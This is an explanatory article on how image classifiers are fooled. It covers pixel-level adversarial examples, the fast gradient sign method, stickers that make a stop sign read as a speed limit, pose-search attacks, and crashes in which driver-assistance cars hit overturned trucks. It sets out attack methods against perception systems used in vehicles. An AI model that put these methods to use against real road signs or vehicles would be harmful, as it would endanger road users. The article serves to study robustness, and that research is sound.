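# How unusual poses and physical-world attacks fool visual classifiers

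## What does it mean to fool an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and assigns a score to each label in a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. Engineers build these networks into the software of cars, drones and robots. Fooling a classifier means making it mislabel something that a person would easily recognise.

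Changing an object's pose or its surface can fool an image classifier. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered a 3D computer model of a school bus. Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled the bus correctly from the front but mislabelled it once they had flipped it over. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign without moving it. A classifier that they had trained on American road signs then labelled it Speed Limit 45.

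### From pixels to a score

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. An image 200 pixels wide and 200 high is a list of 120,000 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by its weights (the adjustable numbers), adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers to produce one raw total for each label. A last step, the softmax, turns the totals into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. If the raw total for label i is zᵢ, its score is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the labels. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer, and researchers call that score its confidence.

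A fooled classifier may favor the wrong label by a wide or a narrow margin. When Eykholt and colleagues photographed their stickered stop sign straight on from five feet, the classifier gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence score of 0.64, with "lane ends" next at 0.11. From 15 degrees to the side, Speed Limit 45 scored 0.39 and the correct label, Stop, scored 0.30. Each score is a share of a fixed total, which the classifier divides among the labels on its list even when the picture shows none of them. A score of 0.64 does not mean that the classifier is right 64 times in 100. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), a historical survey, points out that a network normally has to give some label, so it is no surprise that it gives one to a meaningless pattern. It is more surprising that the confidence can be so high.

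A training program sets the classifier's weights using a large set of labelled photographs. For each photograph, it computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct label got a low score. It then uses a procedure called backpropagation to find which direction to move each weight to make the loss smaller, and moves it a little that way. An attacker can apply the same calculation to the pixels, holding the weights fixed and finding which small change to each pixel would make the loss larger. Most attacks on classifiers start from this calculation.

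### ImageNet, and what a test score covers

Much of the field has taken its photographs from ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made it the standard test. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one a single correct label from 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their programs on one set of images and submitted answers for another set, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The version in common use has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Researchers mostly report accuracy on the validation images because the test labels are still secret, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

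The share of images for which a classifier's top-scoring label matches the official one is still the number that papers on visual recognition report most often, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Inception-v3, the classifier in the school-bus study, scored about 77%. The best model that Volkov and colleagues measured, EVA-02, reached 91.33% on the original labels. GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, reached 72.54%.

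The gap between those last two means little. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images had more than one valid label. On the new labels, GPT-5.4 gained about five percentage points and EVA-02 almost nothing. Their scoring accepts any valid label, which makes it more lenient than the original scoring, but leniency alone would have helped both models. A specialist classifier trained on ImageNet seems to learn the dataset's labelling habits too.

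Even with perfect labels, the validation score would be evidence only about photographs of the kind that people put on Flickr. The validation photographs come from the same sort of source as the training photographs. Statisticians call such images in-distribution, meaning that the same process produced them. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the model was trained on, and accuracy on the usual images is no guide to accuracy on such inputs. With 50,000 validation images and 1,000 categories, each category has about 50 images. If one of the 50 school buses were lying on its roof, misclassifying it would lower the classifier's accuracy by 0.002 of a percentage point. A classifier could therefore fail on every overturned bus in the world without a noticeable effect on its score.

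### One object, or a whole scene

An image classifier takes an image, usually with one main object, and picks a label for the whole image. An object detector finds where objects are in a scene and labels each one, typically with a box drawn around it. Russakovsky and colleagues ran separate contests for the two and scored them differently. They scored detectors on recall, the share of real objects the program found, and precision, the share of its reported objects that were real.

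A detector can thus go wrong in ways that a classifier cannot. It can miss a real object, as in a hiding attack, or report an object that is not there, as in an appearing attack. The difference matters for the stop sign because Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before passing it to their classifier. A car must locate the sign itself, so a result about a classifier does not carry over to a car without further evidence.

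### Pose

An object's pose is its position and rotation relative to the camera, described by six numbers. Three give its position left or right, up or down, and nearer or farther away. The other three are angles. Yaw is the turn a bus makes at a junction, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll leans it to one side. A bus has a roll of 90 degrees when it lies on its side and 180 degrees when it lies on its roof. The canonical pose is the upright view in which people usually photograph an object, and it covers a small part of the range of possible poses.

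Changing an object's pose alters nearly every pixel that shows it. A person can see that two pictures show the same bus in different poses, even though the pictures have very different pixel values. The first adversarial examples, by contrast, differed only slightly from the original images in their pixel values.

### The first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for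 the label l, adjusting the weighting until they found a small change that worked.

Changes that a viewer could hardly see made AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The attack worked on every image tested. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

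The networks failed because of the direction of the changes, not because any disturbance would fool them. In a comparison on handwritten digits, they still classified about half the images correctly when random noise made the digits hardly readable. When the changes were roughly a sixteenth of that size but computed to fool them, they classified none correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift pushes the total the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. For 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, a change too small to see, the total moves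 by 10.5, which could easily decide between two labels. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its ups and downs mostly cancel.

Deep networks are not this simple, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave closely enough to it. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss J responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

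This takes a single step, whereas the earlier method needed a long search. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full pixel range (a visible change, though people can still read the digits), one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural images but fail on unnatural ones. Two years later, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported that one fixed, barely visible pattern could fool a network on most natural images, so an attacker didn't need to calculate a new pattern for each picture.

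The networks in these results are long out of date, but researchers still study the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example much as Szegedy and colleagues did, as a natural-looking input very close to a real one. Common usage is broader and includes plainly visible changes, such as stickers on a stop sign. Alcorn and colleagues also apply the term to unusual poses, which don't involve pixel-by-pixel closeness to a real image.

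### What the attacker wants and knows

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, usefully separates an attacker's goals from the attacker's knowledge. An attacker whose goal is one chosen wrong label, such as Speed Limit 45 for a stop sign, is making a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and is easier, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack it counts. When Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug, a classifier gave the label they wanted, "cash machine", in 71.4% of the photographs and some wrong label in all of them.

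The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has the intended effect, counting only those where the classifier recognises the untouched object. If a classifier correctly labels photographs of a clean sign from 90 of 100 views, and adding stickers produces the intended label in 72 of those 90, the rate is 80%. The calculation excludes the other ten views because the classifier fails there even without the stickers.

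In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including its weights, and can compute directly how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. An attacker who can query the model can estimate each pixel's effect by changing one number at a time, but Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that a single step on a 200 by 200 colour image would take 120,001 queries.

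An easier route is to attack a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, in place of the target. The attacker may train the surrogate on the target's answers, then builds a white-box attack against it and hopes that the attack transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer when they made adversarial digits for one small network and fed them to another with half as many units in each hidden layer. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, though somewhat stronger random noise caused it no errors. When the digits were made for the second network instead, the first got only 6.6% wrong, so an attacker cannot count on transfer.

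### Accident and attack

All the pixel-level attacks assume that someone can edit the image after the camera has taken it. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that this is much of a threat in practice, because an intruder with that much access to a system might as well change the answer directly. They find physical attacks more realistic. These make a model err by changing the scene instead of the image file. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern (often a sticker) computed to make a model err when it is in view. Anyone who can walk up to a road sign can apply one. Physical changes have to be more visible, though, since a camera may not register changes as faint as those Szegedy and colleagues used.

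A person can fool a classifier by changing an object's surface or its pose relative to the camera. Unusual poses also occur by accident, as when a bus overturns in a crash. Alcorn and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and suggest that the view may have been out-of-distribution for the system. Such a failure is mainly a failure to generalise from familiar views to rare ones, so it matters how often those rare views occur. A computed sticker, however, almost never arises by chance. Ordinary graffiti is common on road signs, but like random noise added to an image's pixels, it isn't designed to fool a classifier. If an attacker can find one pattern that works, it doesn't matter how rare that pattern is among all possible patterns.

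Unusual poses and deliberate attacks overlap somewhat, because someone can also choose a pose to fool a classifier. Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would make the classifier give a particular wrong label, which is a targeted attack in every respect except that the object's surface is unchanged. Mucsányi and colleagues place the study on the boundary between two intentions, testing how well a classifier generalises and attacking it. The same overturned bus can serve either purpose, depending on who chose the pose and why.

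## What happens when a familiar object is turned to an unusual pose?

The overturned school bus shows that a change of pose can fool a classifier, but not how often this happens. Alcorn and colleagues tried to measure that in work they presented in 2019 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. They rendered 30 familiar objects in millions of random poses and found that Inception-v3 mislabeled them about 97% of the time. What this implies about classifiers depends heavily on how they chose the poses.

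### Thirty objects and a renderer

Nobody can photograph a bus from every angle, so Alcorn and colleagues used 3D computer models. Each model describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles with an image wrapped over it. A program called a renderer combines the model with a background, lights and a camera to produce an ordinary picture. Changing the six pose numbers turns or moves the bus in that picture.

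The researchers bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, each matching one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They counted 20 vehicles, such as a fire engine and a jeep, and 10 other things found in streets, such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. They kept a model only if its renders could pass for photographs and Inception-v3 recognised it with high confidence. Without the second condition, a wrong label in an odd pose might only have meant that the model was a poor likeness.

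To test ordinary views, they stood each object upright, placed the camera at three distances, and turned the object through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees, which gave 36 views per object. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these views correctly, with an average confidence of 0.78, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's photographs. It probably did better on the renders partly because of how the objects were selected, but the test shows that it could usually recognize these objects when they were upright.

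The background was white in this check and a uniform grey (the average colour of an ImageNet photograph) in the main experiments. Alcorn and colleagues left out real scenery because they wanted to test recognition of the object itself, and earlier researchers had found that a classifier can sometimes predict the right label from the scenery alone.

### Three ways to search for a pose

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to give the bus some particular wrong label t. Write w for the six pose numbers, R(w) for the picture that the renderer draws, and fₜ for the score that the classifier gives to label t. The attacker wants

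w* = the w that makes fₜ(R(w)) as large as possible

Szegedy and colleagues had posed a similar problem for pixels. In the pose problem, only six numbers can change, while the object's shape and surface, the lighting and the background stay fixed. Alcorn and colleagues tried three ways to solve it.

Random search draws poses at random and keeps the best. It draws each of the three rotation angles uniformly from the full circle and places the object's centre anywhere in a region that the camera sees. Early runs suggested that the object's distance from the camera mattered a great deal, so the researchers refined the method for targeted attacks. They drew ten random poses at each of 30 depths, picked the two depths that gave the target label its best scores, and searched at random between them.

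The second method estimates which way to move. It nudges one pose number slightly up and slightly down, renders both pictures, and compares the classifier's loss L for the target label:

slope ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001

Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its cosine and sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree would count as close together. This gave nine numbers to adjust instead of six. For each number, the search renders the object with the number slightly raised and slightly lowered, then compares the losses to estimate how the number affects the loss. This estimate is called a finite difference, and making it for all nine numbers takes 18 rendered pictures. The search then moves the whole pose a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process for 100 steps.

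The third method is meant to calculate the slope exactly. In an ordinary renderer, the triangle shown at a pixel can change abruptly as the pose changes, so backpropagation can't pass through the renderer. A differentiable renderer replaces these abrupt changes with a smooth approximation, so backpropagation can run from the classifier's loss back through the picture to the pose.

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues picked 50 wrong labels and made 50 attempts at each with every method. The median success rate was 78% for random search, 92% for finite differences and 32% for the differentiable renderer. The last rate seems to reflect flaws in the renderer more than in the approach, because its gradients were noisy and its images cruder. They warn that this result isn't directly comparable with the other two.

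The advantage of finite differences over random search is also less clear than the results suggest. Both methods started from the best pose found in a preliminary random search and ran for 100 iterations, but each iteration of finite differences used 18 pictures, while random search tried only one new pose. With an equal number of pictures, random search might have narrowed the gap. The targets were also easy, because they were the 50 wrong labels that random search had already produced most often for each object. The 92% success rate therefore doesn't show that an attacker can make the classifier assign any chosen label to an object.

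Mucsányi and colleagues class the study as a white-box attack. That label fits the differentiable renderer, which requires the classifier's weights. But the two more successful methods use only the classifier's output scores, so they would work as black-box attacks against any classifier whose scores are available. Estimating a slope takes only 18 queries because there are so few numbers to adjust.

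### Three million pictures of each object

For their main measurement, Alcorn and colleagues drew a million random poses of each object under each of three lighting levels, without aiming for any particular label, and recorded how Inception-v3 classified them. For the median object, the classifier was correct 3.09% of the time.

Accuracy varied widely between objects. It was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and near the middle for the school bus, at 3.48%. It was much higher for the motor scooter (20.49%), the street sign (26.32%) and the umbrella, which the classifier recognised in 49.88% of its poses. The mean across all 30 objects was 7.1%. Lighting made little difference in absolute terms. For the median object, accuracy varied by at most 2.29 percentage points between any two lighting levels.

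The wrong answers covered nearly the whole list of labels, though Alcorn and colleagues had expected each object to be mistaken mainly for things that resemble it. Across the 30 objects, the classifier gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels at least once, and it gave 132 of them for every object. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because there were 90 million pictures and a label had to come top only once to count. The count of confident errors is stronger evidence. When the researchers counted only wrong labels with a score above 0.7, they still found 797 different ones, with a median of 240 per object.

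Most wrong answers had low confidence scores, though. The median score across objects was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones. Software that ignored low-scoring answers would discard many of these errors, but also many correct labels.

Confident errors occurred fairly evenly at all angles and positions. Correct labels clustered around a few angles and at short distances from the camera.

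### Which poses the 97% counts

Few of the random poses show a bus as a driver would normally see it. Pitch is drawn uniformly from 360 degrees, so the chance that it lies within 30 degrees of level is 60/360, or 1/6. The same is true of roll, so both conditions hold in (1/6)² = 1/36 of the draws. The chance that the bus is roughly upright is twice that, because two sets of angles describe every orientation. Adding 180 degrees to the yaw and the roll, and replacing the pitch with 180 degrees minus the pitch, leaves the bus in the same position. The bus is therefore roughly upright in 2/36 of the samples, or about 5.6%.

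A classifier that was right on all of those poses and wrong on every other pose would score 5.6%. It would fail on 94% of poses, yet it would work on nearly every vehicle standing on its wheels.

Drawing the angles uniformly also doesn't make every orientation equally likely. It over-represents objects that point straight up or down, much as points drawn uniformly in latitude and longitude would crowd around the poles of a globe. If every orientation were equally likely, the roughly upright share would be 1/12, or 8.3%, but the argument would still hold.

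Distance lowers the score further. In the ordinary views, the camera was 4, 6 or 8 units from the object, in the renderer's own scale. In the random poses, the object's depth varied over a range of 28 units, which in the matching set-up for the differentiable renderer meant distances from 2 to 30. If the same held in the main experiment, half of the random poses put the object at least twice as far away as the farthest ordinary view, so it would cover at most a quarter of the area it covers in that view. The sampling also guaranteed only that the object's centre was inside the frame, so a bus close to the camera could be partly cut off.

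Tests on balls suggest that distance and cropping can't explain most of the failures. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random sampling on five balls, whose appearance changes little when they turn. Inception-v3 misclassified the three soccer balls only 4%, 4% and 5% of the time. It misclassified a volleyball 47% of the time and a ping-pong ball 48% of the time, but many of those errors were reasonable, such as calling the ping-pong ball a golf ball. The comparison isn't exact, because a soccer ball's distinctive pattern may survive shrinking better than a van's details would. Still, the classifier performed well when position and distance varied and orientation hardly mattered.

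For the second result, Alcorn and colleagues varied the pitch and roll of 15 four-wheeled vehicles while keeping them centred, near the camera and at a fixed yaw. The classifier mislabelled all 15 vehicles in 83% of poses, apparently on this same grid of pitch and roll, and got at least one right in the other 17%. A classifier that recognised vehicles only within about 52 degrees of upright in pitch and roll would produce the same figure. This result is more favourable than the 3.09% figure, but the classifier still failed in most orientations, even at close range.

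Strict scoring may account for some of the errors. ImageNet has separate labels for minibus, minivan, moving van, police van and beach wagon (an estate car), and all five scored below 1%. Labeling a minivan a beach wagon counts as a failure, although the mistake would matter little to a driver. However, similar labels can't explain why each object received hundreds of different wrong labels with high confidence, and a later test with coarser labels also produced very low scores for most of the vehicles.

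Some poses may have no correct label. Alcorn and colleagues call the task of assigning a class to an arbitrary pose ill-posed. If a bus is so close that a single yellow panel fills the frame, a person couldn't name it either. Alcorn's team didn't measure how many of the random poses people could recognise, but later researchers measured this for other sets of unusual poses.

The 3.09% is therefore best read as a share of a mathematical space of poses. It doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on the road, which also depends on how often each pose occurs there. Still, Inception-v3 recognized most objects in only a small part of that space, and a vehicle on its side or roof usually lay outside that part.

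### How small a turn is enough?

Alcorn and colleagues also tested how much an object's pose has to change before the classifier mislabels it. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They then changed only one of the six pose numbers, giving it 100 random new values, and recorded how many of the new pictures were mislabelled and the smallest change that caused an error. The table gives medians over poses and objects.

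| What changed | New values that broke the label | Smallest change that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up or down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The experiment started from random poses that the classifier happened to label correctly, often with a modest score, rather than from canonical poses. When the correct label leads only narrowly, a small drop in its score is enough for another label to overtake it. The result therefore doesn't show that tipping an upright bus by 8 degrees makes it unrecognisable. A bus seen upright from the front might still be recognised after a much larger tilt.

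A rough calculation suggests that part of the explanation is that the starting poses were close to the edge of what the network recognised. The classifier mislabelled the object at 81% of new roll values, so it recognised the object over the remaining 19% of the circle, or about 68 degrees. If those 68 degrees formed one unbroken band, a random starting pose inside it would typically be 17 degrees from the nearer edge, but the measured distance was about 9 degrees. For yaw, the same calculation gives a band of 112 degrees and a typical distance of 28 degrees, but the measured distance was about 10 degrees.

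These figures mix medians from different objects, so they support only tentative conclusions. They suggest that the recognised poses form several patches, or one patch with a ragged border, rather than a single smooth region around the upright view. Starting poses would then lie near an edge because the patches would have so little interior. In that case small turns can affect recognition, but how much they do so close to an ordinary view is still unknown.

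### Do the same poses fool other models?

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether poses that fool one network also fool others. For each object, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9 and showed them to two other networks trained on ImageNet. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9% of the poses per object, and ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, mislabelled a median of 99.4%.

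AlexNet mislabels almost all random poses of these objects, so its failure on poses chosen to fool Inception-v3 is weak evidence that such poses transfer between models. In a separate experiment on retraining, Alcorn and colleagues measured AlexNet's error on random poses of the same 30 objects and found a median of 99.67%. Its error on the poses that fooled Inception-v3 was only about a quarter of a percentage point higher. The team gave no such baseline for ResNet-50, so its 99.4% error is hard to interpret.

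When ResNet-50 misclassified a pose, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 27.7% of the time, and AlexNet did so for 10.1% of its own errors. The networks choose among a thousand labels, so this much agreement is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that networks trained on the same photographs make some of the same mistakes on unusual poses.

The test on an object detector, YOLOv3, had better comparisons. YOLOv3 was trained on MS COCO, a different set of photographs with 80 broader classes, such as "car" and "truck". Alcorn and colleagues used only the 13 objects that matched one of those classes and that YOLOv3 recognized well in ordinary views, where its accuracy was 93.80%. Its accuracy fell to 81.03% on random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, and to 24.50% on poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

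The fall from 81% to 24.5% is the study's best evidence of transfer. A view that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, even though the two learned different tasks from different photographs. This could be because both sets of photographs leave out the same views, or because some of the views are hard for any observer.

Results for individual objects differed widely from the average. YOLOv3 still found the jeans (which counted as a person) in 69.85% of the fooling poses and the umbrella in 67.19%, but it found the school bus in only 4 of 1,350. It labeled the police van correctly in 4.07%, although "car" was accepted as a correct label, and it did worse on the moving van and trailer truck. YOLOv3 therefore rarely recognized these vehicles even when broader labels counted as correct.

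### Renders and real photographs

All of these counts come from computer-rendered images. If a classifier failed because the renders looked artificial, the results wouldn't apply to a real bus. Alcorn and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and tested for it in several ways.

They first took photographs of objects such as cars, edited each object out, and rendered a 3D model of it in the same place and pose. On 56 such pairs, Inception-v3 gave the same top label to the render and the photograph 71.43% of the time. This agreement is good, but not close enough to treat a render as a photograph. The pairs also used 17 extra objects and the cruder differentiable renderer, so they support the main experiment only indirectly.

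They then started from real photographs, collecting 150 from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each of the 30 objects, and rendering the objects in matching poses. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. This result has the same weakness as the AlexNet comparison, because the classifier mislabels about 97% of random renders anyway. Stronger evidence is that it sometimes made the same mistake on both the photograph and the render, such as calling a street sign a spatula or a tow truck a lawn mower.

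Stronger evidence comes from ordinary-looking photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. It correctly labelled about 45% of the matching renders. The 3D versions were, if anything, easier to recognise than the real objects, which counts against the idea that poor graphics caused the failures.

Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles. Inception-v3 recognised all four in their usual poses but mislabelled some of the frames with high confidence. This confirms that real objects in unusual poses can fool the classifier, but we can't tell from it how often that happens, because the researchers picked out the failures, as they had with the internet photographs.

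They suspected that ImageNet lacked such views. For some of the fooling renders, they searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same object for the five most similar images. None showed a similar pose. But they measured similarity with AlexNet's internal features, and AlexNet itself performs poorly on these poses, so the search could have missed an overturned bus even if the photographs included one.

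### Driver-assistance cars and overturned trucks

Alcorn and colleagues chose traffic objects with self-driving cars in mind. The fatal Tesla crash they mention was probably the one near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, which the US National Transportation Safety Board covered in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The truck in that crash was upright, and two later crashes look much more like the overturned school bus.

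On 1 June 2020, traffic cameras in Taiwan recorded a Tesla Model 3 running into a white delivery truck that lay on its side across a motorway. According to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020), another vehicle slowed and drove around the truck before the Tesla hit it, and the Tesla's driver was unhurt. He said that he had Autopilot on, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise.

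The highway police based their preliminary account, quoted in CleanTechnica's *The Latest “My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot” Kerfuffle* (2020), on the driver's statement. He said he was driving at about 110 km/h and braked when he saw the truck, but too late to stop. Nobody had yet analysed the car's recorded data, so the account does not establish whether Autopilot was engaged or how its software interpreted the truck.

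The second crash happened at about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021 near Fontana, California. A lorry had overturned five minutes earlier and was blocking two lanes, NDTV reported. A Tesla Model 3 hit it, killing the car's driver, Steven Hendrickson, and injuring the lorry driver and a man who had stopped to help. On 13 May the California Highway Patrol said Autopilot had been engaged. A day later it withdrew the statement and said it still had to determine the driving mode, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had opened a special crash investigation, NBC DFW reported.

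The Wall Street Journal later obtained video and partial data from the Fontana car and showed them to experts. The Journal's video report, transcribed on VoiceTube, treats Autopilot as having been on. One expert thought the system had never trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and "just didn't know what it was". Alcorn and colleagues' work would suggest the same explanation, but the expert was giving an opinion about what probably happened inside the software. Tesla replied that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started braking before the impact. If it did brake, some part of the system had reacted to something ahead, though too late.

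Other explanations would also fit. The Journal also examined a 2021 crash near Los Angeles, using unusually full data supplied by a hacker. A crashed pickup truck was in the road, and one of the Tesla's cameras detected it while another did not. A former Tesla employee who had labelled training images told the Journal that the cameras were often poorly aligned, so the same object could appear in different places to different cameras. Such a failure could happen with an object in any pose.

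An overturned truck is also a stationary obstacle in a fast lane, and Teslas on Autopilot have hit upright stopped vehicles too. The Journal describes a Model 3 that drove into the back of a stopped police car in Orlando. Showing that the truck's pose mattered in Taiwan or Fontana would require knowing how the same car would have responded to an upright truck stopped in the same place, and none of these accounts of the two crashes includes that comparison.

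NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. NHTSA attributed the severity of such crashes to a combination of inattentive drivers and situations beyond Autopilot's ability to detect obstacles or plan a path around them. Of the 109 crashes with suitable data, 59 involved a hazard that an attentive driver could have seen at least five seconds before the crash. The analysis doesn't report overturned vehicles separately or distinguish failing to recognise an object from failing to respond to it.

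In one case, a company blamed an odd orientation for collisions, but the fault was in how its software predicted motion rather than how it classified objects. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, reported that its vehicles had hit the same towed pickup truck in two separate collisions in Phoenix. The pickup and the tow truck were persistently out of line with each other, and Waymo said this led its software to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. It began installing a fix across its fleet on 20 December 2023.

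## Do people fail too, and have newer models closed the gap?

Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 recognised a typical object in only about 3% of random poses, but they did not show the same images to people. Inception-v3 also dates from 2015, and many later networks were trained on far more photographs. Other researchers have since compared newer networks with people on rotated objects, although there is little evidence for models released after 2024.

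### Photographs of objects in random positions

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) is a test set of 50,000 photographs of objects in randomly chosen poses. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, photographed objects in their own homes. For each photograph, software picked one of four rooms, one of three camera angles (from above, from the side, or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone showed an animated box, with its front and top marked, turning into the required pose. Workers then turned the object to match the box, and got within about 20 degrees.

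The team collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and threw out about 48% of them. Some showed the wrong room, and in 23% of cases a worker who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

Barbu's team tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). ObjectNet covers 313 kinds of household object, but the team scored the networks only on the 113 that also have an ImageNet label. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs of the same kinds of object. ResNet-152, for instance, got 29% right on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better on both sets of photographs, but the gap hardly narrowed.

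Unfamiliar homes and cameras don't seem to explain the whole gap. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet photographs of each kind of object, its accuracy rose only to 50%.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from pose. The researchers compared the best and worst settings of each property and found a difference of 20 points for rotation, 15 for camera angle and 15 for the room. Their method exaggerates these differences because they sorted the settings from best to worst for each kind of object before averaging across objects. Some settings will score higher than others by chance, so sorting produces a gap even when the setting has no effect. Sorting separately for each kind of object still made some sense, since the hardest angle for a chair need not be the hardest for a hammer.

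Much of the 15-point gap between camera angles could be luck. Each kind of object has about 160 photographs, or about 53 per angle. At 29% accuracy, luck alone would typically move each angle's score by roughly 6 points and put the best of the three angles roughly 10 points above the worst. The gaps for rotation and room need the same caution.

A critique titled *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raised a different objection, that Barbu's team should have run image classifiers on only the part of each picture that contained the object, instead of on whole scenes, some of them cluttered. A classifier that names the table instead of the teapot on it is marked wrong, even if it would have recognised the teapot alone. Barbu's team describe their objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, which limits the problem, but some of the 40 to 45 points probably reflect confusion about which object to name.

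People do fail on unusual views, but apparently not often, and they did much better than the networks. In a preliminary check, seven annotators got about 95% right when asked which objects were present in a scene. That was easier than the networks' question, because an annotator could list both the table and the teapot. The photographs that people consistently got wrong showed either an odd-looking example of the object or a view that hid its shape.

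### Thirty-eight networks and 17 objects

ObjectNet varied the room, the camera angle, the rotation and the object itself, so its results can't isolate the effect of pose. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, returned to computer-rendered images so they could rotate an object and change nothing else. They used seventeen 3D models, including a jeep, a forklift, a tank and a rocking chair. They included an object only if ResNet-50 recognised it more than 90% of the time when it was within 10 degrees of upright.

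They rotated each object around one axis at a time, against a plain grey background or one of two photographs of a suitable setting. They counted poses within 10 degrees of upright as usual and all others as unusual, which gave 27,540 pictures of objects in unusual poses.

All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses, by 29.5 points on average. The weakest network lost the most, 45.5 points. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million pictures in addition to ImageNet, lost the least, 14.5 points. Networks trained on more pictures generally lost less accuracy, but the amount of data wasn't the only factor, since SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, did no better than EfficientNet-L2.

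These drops look small next to Alcorn's figures, partly because the test was easier. Some of the single-axis rotations were around the vertical axis, which keeps a jeep on its wheels and only shows its side or back. The objects also stayed the same size. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects around all three axes together, every network lost another 6 to 16.5 points. When they varied the size too, the total drop from usual poses grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points.

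A simple product predicted the combined result well for most of the networks:

P(right when turned and resized) ≈ P(right when turned) × P(right when resized)

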